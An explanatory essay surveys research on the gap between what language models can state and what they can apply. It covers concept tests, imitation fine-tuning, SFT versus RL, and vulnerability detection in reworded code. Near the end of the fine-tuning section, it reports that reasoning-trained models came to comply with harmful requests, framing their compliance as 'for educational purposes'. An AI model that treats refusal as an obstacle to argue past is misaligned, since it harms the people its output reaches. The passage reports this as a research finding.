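In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues from MIT, Harvard and the University of Chicago tested whether models can use the concepts they define. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, writes a verse that doesn't follow it, and then acknowledges that the words don't rhyme. They named the phenomenon after Potemkin villages, the facades said to have hidden the fact that nothing stood behind them.

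"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and calls the correct one f*. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore pick a few questions, called a keystone, that nobody with a mistaken f would get all right. If a model passes the keystone but its f still differs from f*, it has "potemkin understanding", and the exam is not a valid test of the model even though it is valid for people.

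In one study, seven models defined 32 concepts: 12 from literature (such as slant rhyme), 9 from game theory (such as Pareto optimality) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). Of the definitions, 94.2 percent were correct. For each concept it had defined correctly, a model then had to judge whether examples fit the concept, produce an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

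The published failure rates need some care. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate for classification:

failure rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy).

The published classification rate is double the share of wrong answers, so a rate of 1 means no better than guessing. The rates for generation and editing are not doubled, because guessing almost never succeeds on those tasks. The table gives the published classification rate, then the undoubled share of wrong answers for all three tasks.

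| Model | Classification, published rate | Classification, wrong | Generation, wrong | Editing, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
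| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers, that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human baseline. The complaint about doubling is mostly a matter of taste, but the reply corrects for it wrongly. It halves all three columns, including generation and editing, which had not been doubled, so it gives their error rates as 20 percent instead of 40.

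Mancoridis and colleagues argue from selected examples that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, but they did not give the tasks to a comparison group. This is a weakness because some of the tasks are hard for reasons that have little to do with the concept. One task was to create a game with three options per player, a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes and no repeated number. Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, but each model had at most nine of these tasks, and a person who can define Pareto optimality might well need several attempts too. For the psychological biases, models had to classify posts from a Reddit forum where people ask if they are overreacting, and the majority view of three psychologists counted as the right answer.

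The breakdown by subject supports this and shows a difference that an average over the three subjects hides. DeepSeek-R1 is the only one of the seven models that reasons at length before answering. It misclassified 9 percent of the examples in game theory, where one can work out the answer, but 41 percent of those involving psychological biases, where one mostly can't.

In a further test, each model produced examples and non-examples of a concept and later judged its own work. The judgments of GPT-4o and Claude-3.5 often contradicted their earlier answers, with scores of 0.64 and 0.61 on the same doubled scale. The reasoning models OpenAI o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were far more consistent, scoring 0.03 and 0.04. These contradictions are much harder to blame on ambiguous posts or disputed labels, because the model supplies both answers.

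Reasoning models did not always do better. In an automated test, a model wrote new questions related to one it had got right, answered them and then graded the answers. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a failure rate of 0.50, compared with 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3. But the test counts a grading error as a failure of understanding. In the paper's example, Claude correctly answers that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then rejects that answer when grading it.

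### Newer models and a different account

None of the seven models is current. More recent tests, on other subjects, still find a gap between stating knowledge and using it, though its size varies widely. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares questions about what a character in a story knows with applied questions about what the character will do or whether the behaviour is reasonable. On one benchmark, a Llama model got 99.4 percent of the knowledge questions right and 27.5 percent of the applied ones. On another, the gaps ranged from 8.5 points to slightly below zero, and on a third, a Qwen model did better on the applied questions. Changes to prompting and training recovered part of the loss, so at least some of the errors came from failing to apply knowledge the model already had. In medicine, *GAPS* (2025) reports that models did substantially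 worse at deciding what to do for a particular patient than at explaining a condition, even when the prompt contained all the relevant information.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested more capable models on physics problems set in invented worlds. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of five trials, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini 3.1 Pro one. Five trials are too few to rank them, but the models failed at different steps, which a single score for "understanding physics" would not show. Gemini usually failed at the first step, while Claude always passed it and sometimes failed at the second.

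In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, the philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026) offer an explanation for such unevenness. They compare a language model to a jury that works in relays, with new jurors each day who read some of their predecessors' notes and add their own. Some jurors are experts and others judge witnesses by their manner, but the jury returns one verdict. The comparison draws on research into the inner workings of models, which has found that many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to a single output. Queloz and Beckmann argue that people who can explain something can usually also use it, so a good explanation is reasonable evidence of wider ability. In a model, however, different mechanisms may produce the explanation and the use. A wrong answer may likewise hide a sound procedure that other mechanisms outweighed.

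If this is right, a correct definition followed by a misjudged example needs no special explanation, and the keystone method fails for models, as Mancoridis and colleagues say. But both papers may overstate how consistent people are. The student who filed a problem under "friction" also knew a principle that his label didn't show. Without a human baseline, nobody knows how much larger the gap is in models.

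### Where the results agree and conflict

In both the sorting test and the definition test, models were good at naming the relevant principle when a prompt asked for it, but the results differ on how well they could apply it. GPT-5 correctly answered 52 of the 60 exam questions used in the sorting test, and most of its errors were on circuit diagrams and questions that required drawing light rays with a ruler. The models in the Potemkin study correctly defined nearly all the concepts but often misapplied them. This difference may be because GPT-5 is newer, or because exam physics has settled answers and a huge supply of worked examples, whereas few people publish worked examples of hyperbaton. These studies don't show which explanation is right. Either way, sorting problems well is weak evidence that a model will apply the principle in a less familiar setting.

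Similarity followed wording in the embedding study, while learning followed method in the transfer experiment. These results are compatible because similarity and learning are different things, and the transfer experiment measured both. Its embeddings rated same-topic problems as closer to the target than same-method problems, yet training on the same-topic problems helped less, and it made Qwen worse. Embedding similarity between two texts is therefore a poor guide to what a language model will learn from them.

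The results of the transfer experiment and the Potemkin study are harder to reconcile. Small models in the transfer experiment gained from a shared method even when the topic changed, while larger models in the Potemkin study failed to use concepts they could define. One possible explanation is that a worked solution, unlike a definition, shows a method in use, so a model may learn to apply what it has seen applied. That would be encouraging for anyone who trains models on demonstrations, but it depends on whether the small models learned the reasoning in those solutions or only its form, which can't be determined from final answers alone.

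## Fine-tuning experiments on what demonstrations pass on

In 2023 many developers built chatbots by fine-tuning freely available models on ChatGPT's answers. Some reported near parity with ChatGPT, and Vicuna's developers claimed 90 percent of its quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims by training their own imitation models and measuring style and knowledge separately.

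### Copying ChatGPT

The base models were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion. The training data were about 50,000 conversations users had posted online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from chat servers. The largest runs used 150 million tokens.

About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged around 70 percent of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

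But LLaMA did worse on factual questions after training on ChatGPT's conversations. On Natural Questions, which asks for short facts such as the year of a film's release, the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 20 to 15 and the smaller one fell from 17 to 10. ChatGPT scored 31. The trained models didn't improve on tests of general knowledge or programming either.

The workers approved because the copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13 percent of the time, the most heavily trained copy 81 percent, and ChatGPT itself, when given the prompt again, 83 percent. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent, the same as ChatGPT's. In one example, a copy explains the difference between two machine-learning methods with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT does,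 but its explanation is completely wrong. A worker who didn't know the subject would have had to look it up to notice.

The drop in Natural Questions scores probably overstates the damage. The test counts only exact matches with the expected answer, so a chatty reply can be marked wrong even if it contains the right fact. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between the conversational training data and the format of the tests.

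A narrower experiment supports this. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions and trained LLaMA on those instead. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 20 to 27, closing most of the gap to ChatGPT. A few thousand pairs can't contain many of the facts in a broad quiz, so the model probably already knew many of the answers and learned to give them briefly. Gudibande and colleagues similarly think that modest fine-tuning mostly helps a model extract knowledge it has. They also warn that demonstrations containing facts the model doesn't know may teach it to guess.

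The models trained to imitate ChatGPT also picked up its safety style. On prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, their output became less toxic with more imitation data, because they learned to decline as ChatGPT does. The same training did not improve their factual knowledge.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) generalized this kind of observation into the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training as an assistant mainly teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small number of good demonstrations should be enough for that later training.

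To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 examples. Three quarters came from question-and-answer forums and the how-to site wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest in a uniform style. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged its answers as good or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65 percent of comparisons with an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

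But the same kind of evidence had misled people about the ChatGPT copies. Crowd workers reward style, so their preferences can't establish that style was all the model needed to learn. The researchers' own check is somewhat more informative. They read 50 answers closely and found that 44 met the prompt's requirements.

Thirteen of LIMA's 1,000 training examples fully or partly refused a request and explained why. LIMA responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It was more likely to respond unsafely when that intent was implicit. The examples had apparently taught it to refuse requests that look harmful, but not to reliably infer what a user intends.

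In February 2025 Chen, Perin and colleagues, in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), tried to measure how much of this later training is superficial. A language model turns the text so far, x, into a long list of numbers h = f(x), and a final layer W turns that list into a score for each possible next token. They kept f from the pretrained model and trained only an adjustment ΔW to the final layer, so that the scores

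(W + ΔW) f(x)

came as close as possible to those of the finished chat model. The adjusted model can change which words it prefers, but at each step it has to work from whatever the pretrained model has already computed. Chen and colleagues call whatever it can learn in this way superficial knowledge. They applied the method to Meta's LLaMA 2 in two sizes.

| Test | Size | Pretrained model | New final layer only | Finished chat model |
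|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, correct | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| School mathematics, correct | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Harmfulness (0 is best) | 7B | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harmfulness (0 is best) | 13B | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The new final layer reproduced the whole gain in safety and, on average, 58 percent of the gain in mathematics and 78 percent of the gain in truthfulness. One example shows what was missing. A customer buys pastries for $204, $160 and $330. The pretrained model adds up three unit prices and ignores the quantities. The model with the new layer sets the problem out properly and gets all three multiplications right, but gives the total as $894. The finished chat model gives the correct total, $694.

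In the safety experiment, the final layer can refuse at the right moment only if the pretrained model's internal representations already distinguish harmful requests from others. That distinction may be quite deep, even though training only had to connect it to a refusal. The test set consists of harmful questions, so a perfect score doesn't show whether the model would answer a harmless question with similar wording.

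In the same study, Chen and colleagues trained the two LLaMA 2 models on LIMA's 1,000 examples. Harmfulness rose from 0.80 to 0.82 in the larger model and from 0.66 to 0.84 in the smaller one. The models and prompts differ from those in the original LIMA experiment, but the result suggests that a model can extend a helpful format to harmful requests when so few of its demonstrations are refusals.

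### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "superficial", which has no agreed meaning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed one in February 2026. They define the complexity of a task T at performance level δ as the length of the shortest program P that reaches that level:

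C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }.

A program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would be very long, so the task's complexity, C(T_δ), is large. If the program can call a trained model whose parameters, θ, do not count towards its length, the complexity given the model, C(T_δ | θ), may be small. The superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks have a large C(T_δ) and a small C(T_δ | θ).

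Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers searched for short ones. Some programs put instructions or examples into the prompt, some contain a little training data and fine-tune the model on it, and others contain small sets of extra parameters. The programs save space by compressing text with the model's own predictions, so predictable tokens take up almost no room.

The pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, or roughly a paragraph of plain text) raised the score of Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2 percent. A program the size of a photograph raised it to 78.4 percent.

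They also compared models before and after the training that follows pretraining. After pretraining alone, the smaller Olmo3-7B needed a program of about five million bits to reach its best score in mathematics. In the finished model, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. On this account, later training makes existing abilities much easier to reach. It also raised the best scores, in one model from 58.4 to 82.8 percent, although the developers' training data included practice problems for this test.

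Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to the earlier definition of superficial knowledge because retraining the final layer gives a long program with poor results, and they see no reason to count only what a final layer can read off. The objection is sound, but their own measure counts how much information a model needs, not whether that information concerns form or principle. Replacing `<=` with `<` in the 16-byte buffer example takes very few bits, yet it is the most important edit to that code. A short prompt to work through a problem step by step may likewise lead a model to do real calculation. The 2026 result therefore supports the claim that the abilities are mostly present after pretraining, but not the claim that demonstrations change only style.

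### Good form with wrong answers

Researchers can also separate form from substance by keeping the form of a demonstration and corrupting its content. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often train smaller models on these traces, a practice called distillation. In *Style over Substance* (April 2025), Lippmann and Yang made artificial traces that copied the structure and wording of successful reasoning. Smaller models trained on these did about as well as those trained on real traces. Training improved performance even when the researchers altered the artificial traces to lead to the wrong answer.

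Other work suggests the same. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a distilled student model uses logical connectors and human-sounding expressions much as its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, does. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which reasoning paraphrased by a model, even when it contained errors, was better training material than examples constructed by hand.

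These students may have learned more than a manner of speaking. A trace with a wrong final answer can still break the problem into sensible parts and go back over doubtful steps. The style of written reasoning can also affect its content, because every token a model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow. A model that has just written "let me check that" will probably write a check next. The comment above the 16-byte buffer has no such effect once the code is finished. Whether the style of expert work helps may therefore depend on whether the model has a chance to act on it.

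Text can also pass on more than its recognisable style. In a 2026 experiment, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered 1,000 requests while imitating one of the others. The experimenters removed explicit references to identity and trained three student models on the answers. A classifier trained to distinguish the three models' writing then rated the students' prose as more like the imitated model, by 10.6 percentage points on average. But when asked who they were, the students were no more likely to name the imitated model (a change of 0.3 points, within the margin of error). They named the family of the model that had written the text 17.7 points more often than students trained on human answers did.

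Nobody has identified what in the text carried this information, and a model's answer about its own identity is weak evidence of how it behaves otherwise. Still, the result shows that a student can copy the distinctive writing style of its demonstrations without acquiring everything that usually accompanies it, and that a developer who inspects demonstrations for style may miss some of what a student learns from them.

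### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, is the best-known comparison of demonstrations with trial and error. They gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images, two tasks whose rules they could change.

One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, with the new values given in the prompt. For example, a king, a jack and two aces could now make 24 as (13 + 11) × 1 × 1. The other task was navigating a city. The model learned to give directions as compass points and then had to use "left" and "right".

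A first round of SFT taught the model the output format. One copy of that model then received more SFT, and another received RL with the same amount of computation. The table gives success under the changed rules, for whole card games and for single steps in the navigation task.

| Task under the changed rule | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
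| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

RL improved performance under rules that the model had not practised, though only by three or four points in the card game. SFT reduced it in every case. The third row is the most striking, because the model already handled the new directions correctly 80.8 percent of the time before the extra demonstrations. Training on one fixed rule seems to have taught it to ignore what the prompt said about the rules, rather than failing to teach it a principle.

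The title overstates the paper's own results. Without any SFT, RL failed completely, because the pretrained model produced rambling text in which the scoring program couldn't find an answer to reward. RL also failed to fix a model that had already had too much SFT.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (April 2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues questioned the general claim. They argued that many of the earlier experiments used short demonstrations, little training or weak models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written reasoning and correct answers.

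After one pass through the data, the model showed the familiar pattern of large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses in other subjects. As training continued to eight passes, its scores in programming and science dipped, recovered and ended well above those of the pretrained model. Its answers were longest around the time of the dip, when it kept pursuing unproductive ideas, and later became shorter and more accurate. A researcher who stopped early would have concluded that the model had learned only to sound thoughtful, which would have been nearly true at that point.

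Repeating a small set of examples worked better than training once on a larger set. With the same number of training steps, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 61.7 percent on a hard mathematics competition, against 48.0 percent for one pass over 20,000. Performance declined broadly only under an aggressive schedule of 16 passes with a high learning rate that never fell. In a comparison using the same questions, SFT beat RL on all five reasoning tests. Ren and colleagues don't claim that SFT is better in general, because they matched the number of updates but not the total computation, and RL is sensitive to the reward setup.

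### How much data each method sees

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, looked at an imbalance in the data. In their RL runs the model makes eight attempts at each question. If rᵢ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, each attempt receives the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the eight) / (standard deviation of the eight).

If two of the eight attempts are correct, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, none scores better than the others and the model learns nothing from the question. In the usual comparison, SFT trains on just one correct solution per question, an eighth as many examples.

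In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning (RL) raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with one solution per question did worse than RL. SFT came close to RL when it used as many correct solutions as RL had found, about 39,000. It matched RL when the researchers added 98,000 failed attempts, bringing the total to RL's figure of about 138,000. SFT did best, and better than RL, with a mixture that took 90 percent of its examples from the RL-trained model and 10 percent from the larger Qwen3-14B.

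Hou and colleagues' explanation is that larger datasets contain more of the rare methods. They used another model to label the methods in the solutions, and it identified 138, most of them uncommon. Student models trained on more data used the uncommon methods more often on new tasks and solved more questions with them. Hou and colleagues also prove, for a highly simplified one-layer model, that SFT generalises to methods that are common in its data and can fail on very rare ones. This fits the transfer experiment, in which problems that shared a method helped more than problems that shared a topic. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for an explanation in the training data, and tries to close the gap between RL and SFT in models that handle images by filtering their training examples.

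There are two reasons for caution. Most of the best demonstrations came from a model already trained with RL, so the experiment shows that SFT can pass on what RL discovered, but it doesn't show that developers can skip RL. The average over the 12 tasks also seems to depend partly on answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, one SFT model scored 1.1 percent, far below what guessing would give, probably because the scoring program couldn't read its answers. The pretrained model scored only 9.2 percent and the RL-trained model 45.7 percent, so some of RL's apparent gain in reasoning may come from better answer formatting.

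A much smaller experiment found a different division of roles between the two methods. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, used the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B and the GSM8K problems. They put realistic mistakes into the worked solutions, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and carried each mistake through to the end. They tried 361 versions of the training data. In the percentages below, a problem counts as solved if either of two attempts is right.

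SFT alone reached 43.6 percent accuracy with correct solutions and averaged 13.8 percent when every solution was corrupted. But after RL that rewarded correct answers on the original problems, accuracy returned to about 60 percent in both cases. A model's accuracy after SFT was practically unrelated to its accuracy after RL.

The researchers then wrote three-line examples with almost no content, which pose an addition, state a result and repeat it as the answer. In some of them the arithmetic was nonsense, such as 655 + 115 = 26. SFT on eight of these nonsense examples followed by RL gave 69.3 percent, compared with 60.7 percent for the full set of correct solutions followed by RL and 35.0 percent for RL without SFT. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT supplies the form and RL the function.

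That reading is reasonable for this model and this task. Eight false sums can't have taught the model arithmetic, so RL must have drawn on what it had learned in pretraining. The full solutions may have done worse because they limited the model to one way of working, so it explored less. But a 1-billion-parameter model is small even by the standards of these studies, and school arithmetic is unusually well suited to RL because every problem has a numerical answer that a program can check. The approach would work less well for a property that the reward doesn't measure.

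The results with corrupted solutions seem to contradict Lippmann and Yang, whose students improved after training on traces with wrong answers, but the starting models differed. Theirs had already been instruction-tuned, while the 1-billion-parameter model had only been pretrained and was still learning how to set out a solution. Its training solutions also had errors in individual steps, which carry over from one line to the next. A student that can already calculate may learn the organisation of a flawed trace and still do its own calculations, while a weaker one may copy the mistakes.

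### When demonstrations pass on more than form

The clearest condition is that the demonstrations show the work as well as the result. Ren and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on different versions of their data. Three sets used the same mathematics questions. One gave the full reasoning, another gave only the tidy final solutions from the same answers, and the third gave solutions written by people, which were often short and sometimes skipped steps. A fourth set contained reasoning about Countdown instead of real mathematics. In Countdown, players combine given numbers to reach a target (for example, they can make 26 from 3, 5 and 7 as 3 × 7 + 5).

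| Training data | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Mathematics, full reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Mathematics, final solutions only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Mathematics, solutions by people | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| Countdown game, full reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

The model learned much less from the final solutions than from the reasoning, even though the solutions look more like finished expert work and the reasoning contains false starts and corrections. The Countdown result is even harder to explain as copied form or copied facts. Countdown is a number game with no science or programming in it, but solving it takes trial, checking and backtracking, and those habits carried over. This result is the best evidence in these studies that SFT can pass on a procedure.

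The student model also has to be able to carry out the procedure. When trained on the same full reasoning, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, but it had learned the length of the reasoning and continued to write long answers. Size does not fully explain this, because InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger but weaker than Qwen3-14B, gained almost nothing in mathematics from training on Countdown. Limited ability may also explain some of the disappointing results of 2023, when student models were much weaker and their demonstrations were mostly finished answers.

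Demonstrations can also state when a rule applies, which worked examples usually leave out. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, found that models tend to apply Pythagoras' theorem when a question contains the words "right angle", even if the triangle doesn't have one. Physics novices made similar mistakes, while the experts looked for the conditions that a law requires. Peng and Yang's team therefore rewrote training problems as rules. Each rule gives a theorem's conditions, cases where it fails, and a way of matching its terms to the objects in a problem. The table shows accuracy on 500 competition-style problems.

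| Model | Before | After worked solutions | After rules with conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 30.6% | 23.4% | 39.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 40.4% | 35.6% | 45.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.6% | 44.4% | 55.0% |

Training on the rules improved all three models, while training on the worked solutions made two of them worse. Some of the difference may come from the quality of the worked solutions rather than the value of the rules, because Ren and colleagues also saw scores fall after training on terse human-written solutions. Still, the models trained on rules improved on their own starting points without practising on complete problems.

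Demonstrations can pass on behaviour that the developer did not want. Ren and colleagues found that training on mathematics data with full reasoning made models much more likely to comply with harmful requests, although the data contained nothing harmful. Training on only the final solutions to the same problems had a far smaller effect. Before training, the models often refused briefly. Afterwards they tended to begin with a warning, use a phrase such as "for educational purposes" to justify complying, and then do so. This self-justification appeared in 6.3 percent of responses before training, 31.0 percent after training on final solutions and 67.3 percent after training on full reasoning. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to persist and look for ways past obstacles, and that they treated refusal as another obstacle. If so, the demonstrations passed on something deeper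 than style, but mathematics solutions contain no examples of problems that one should decline to solve.

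## Tests on memory-unsafe code: reworded bugs and translation into Rust

Unlike most texts, a program can often be reworded without changing its meaning, because variable names don't affect what it does and unreachable statements never run. Programmers call an edit that leaves a program's behaviour intact a semantics-preserving change. Here is the faulty 16-byte copy again after several such edits.

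```c
char header[16];
int retries = 3;

if (retries > 5) {
    header[0] = 'x';
}
if (!(checked_len > 16)) {
    memcpy(header, src, checked_len);
    header[checked_len] = '\0';
}
```

When `checked_len` is 16, this version still writes a seventeenth byte. The `retries` block never runs and only adds clutter. The new name for the length misleadingly suggests that somebody has already made sure it is safe. Rewording can therefore distinguish readers who work out which bytes the program writes from those who rely on words and familiar layout. The final answers in the mathematics experiments could not distinguish them.

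### Correct verdicts with the wrong reasons

In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether code was vulnerable and why. The paper opens with an answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which correctly flagged a C function as vulnerable. The flaw was a call to `strncpy` that could read past the end of the text it was copying. The model blamed a different line and described the flawed call as "good practice". Using `strncpy` does look careful, because it takes a maximum length and the older `strcpy` doesn't. A programmer who trusted the explanation would probably have fixed the wrong line.

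In the main test, ten other models assessed 114 real vulnerabilities, each in its flawed and its repaired version. GPT-5 then compared every stated cause with one that human experts had confirmed. The models gave a wrong reason for 30.3 percent of their correct verdicts. Those verdicts include repaired functions correctly called safe, which have no flaw to explain, so the share may be higher among correctly flagged flaws. Even the best models correctly explained both versions of a function in fewer than 30 percent of the pairs.

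The researchers also tried naming the weakness class in the prompt. This cut the rate of wrong reasons from 72.5 to 52.0 percent for null dereferences, but made almost no difference for out-of-bounds writes (61.9 against 60.9 percent). This may be because a reader told to expect a null dereference knows nearly everything about what to look for, while a reader told to expect an out-of-bounds write still has to do the arithmetic.

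Real vulnerabilities are hard to reword without accidentally changing them, so Lu and colleagues ran the rewording test on 100 small programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection with known flaws. They removed giveaways such as comments containing the word "FLAW", then reworded the code using 26 kinds of semantics-preserving change. They left the lines that cause the flaw untouched, compiled every reworded program and had two people check that it still did the same thing.

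The score combines two shares. Precision, P, is the share of a model's reported flaws that are real and correctly explained. Recall, R, is the share of the real flaws that the model finds and explains correctly. The combined score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is high only if both are high. The table gives it as a percentage for six of the models and for the average of all ten.

| Model | Plain prompt, original | Plain prompt, reworded | Class named, original | Class named, reworded |
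|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.5 | 11.9 | 67.3 | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0 | 24.1 | 51.5 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 22.9 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
| Grok-4 | 69.2 | 23.6 | 92.8 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 71.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 89.1 | 72.1 | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| Average of ten | 53.5 | 26.8 | 62.0 | 47.5 |

Under the plain prompt, rewording halved the average score, although the faulty lines had not changed. The recall figures imply 50 flawed programs before rewording and 52 after, so the two sets don't match perfectly, but the difference is far too small to matter here.

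Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 22.9 on the reworded programs when asked to look for any flaw and 80.0 when told which weakness to look for (last column). It could evidently follow most of the reworded code, so much of its loss under the plain prompt came from looking in the wrong place. Some of the recovery, though, came from the prompt giving away part of the answer. Dead code also gives a model more to report, and reporting anything but the planted flaw counts as an error. Neither point explains well why QwQ-32B lost more than 20 points even with the weakness named. Claude Sonnet 4 improved slightly in that condition, and its answers showed that it had recognised the inserted changes as artificial.

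The researchers sorted the models' wrong explanations for the real vulnerabilities into 12 types. Inventing nonexistent code was one of the less common types. More often, the models misread the logic inside a function, or collected evidence for a flaw but ignored a check elsewhere in the code that ruled it out. In another type, they mistook a superficial feature of the code for the cause.

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier and worked from a fixed extract of the code. In an exploratory run, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which could look up the surrounding code, scored 78 and 81 on reasoning. Lu and colleagues leave a proper evaluation of agents to future work.

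### Names that point the wrong way

A model can lose accuracy on reworded code because it misses helpful names or because it follows misleading ones. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) designed the Face/Off framework to distinguish these causes. It renames a function's variables without changing its logic. One version uses placeholders such as `var0`. Another uses names from an unrelated function, so code that averages numbers might appear to count them.

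One test gave a model a function whose names came from another function, along with a description of each function. The model had to choose the description that matched the code, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
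| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

The middle column shows that three of the four models did practically as well with placeholders as with the original names, so they could tell what the code did without help from the names. With misleading names, the same models chose the wrong description for between 21 and 27 percent of the functions, because they gave too much weight to the names when these conflicted with the code.

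Misleading names also affected models when they wrote code. Given the start of a function that computes how far the numbers in a list stray from their average, GPT-3.5-turbo completed it correctly with the original names and with placeholders. When the researchers renamed the function `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code that counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference, even though the line it was continuing computed an average.

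Names matter less when the answer is clear from the code. In a control experiment, Shen and colleagues asked models what type of data a variable held, using 317 variables whose types were clear from nearby statements. Misleading names changed accuracy by at most a few points, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose. However, the experiment changed only one name in each program, so the rest of the text could still help the models.

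Warning the models that names might be unreliable, or showing them reworded examples, recovered only part of the lost performance. Smaller models trained on code with placeholder names got better at summarising misleadingly named code but slightly worse on ordinary code, where names are usually right.

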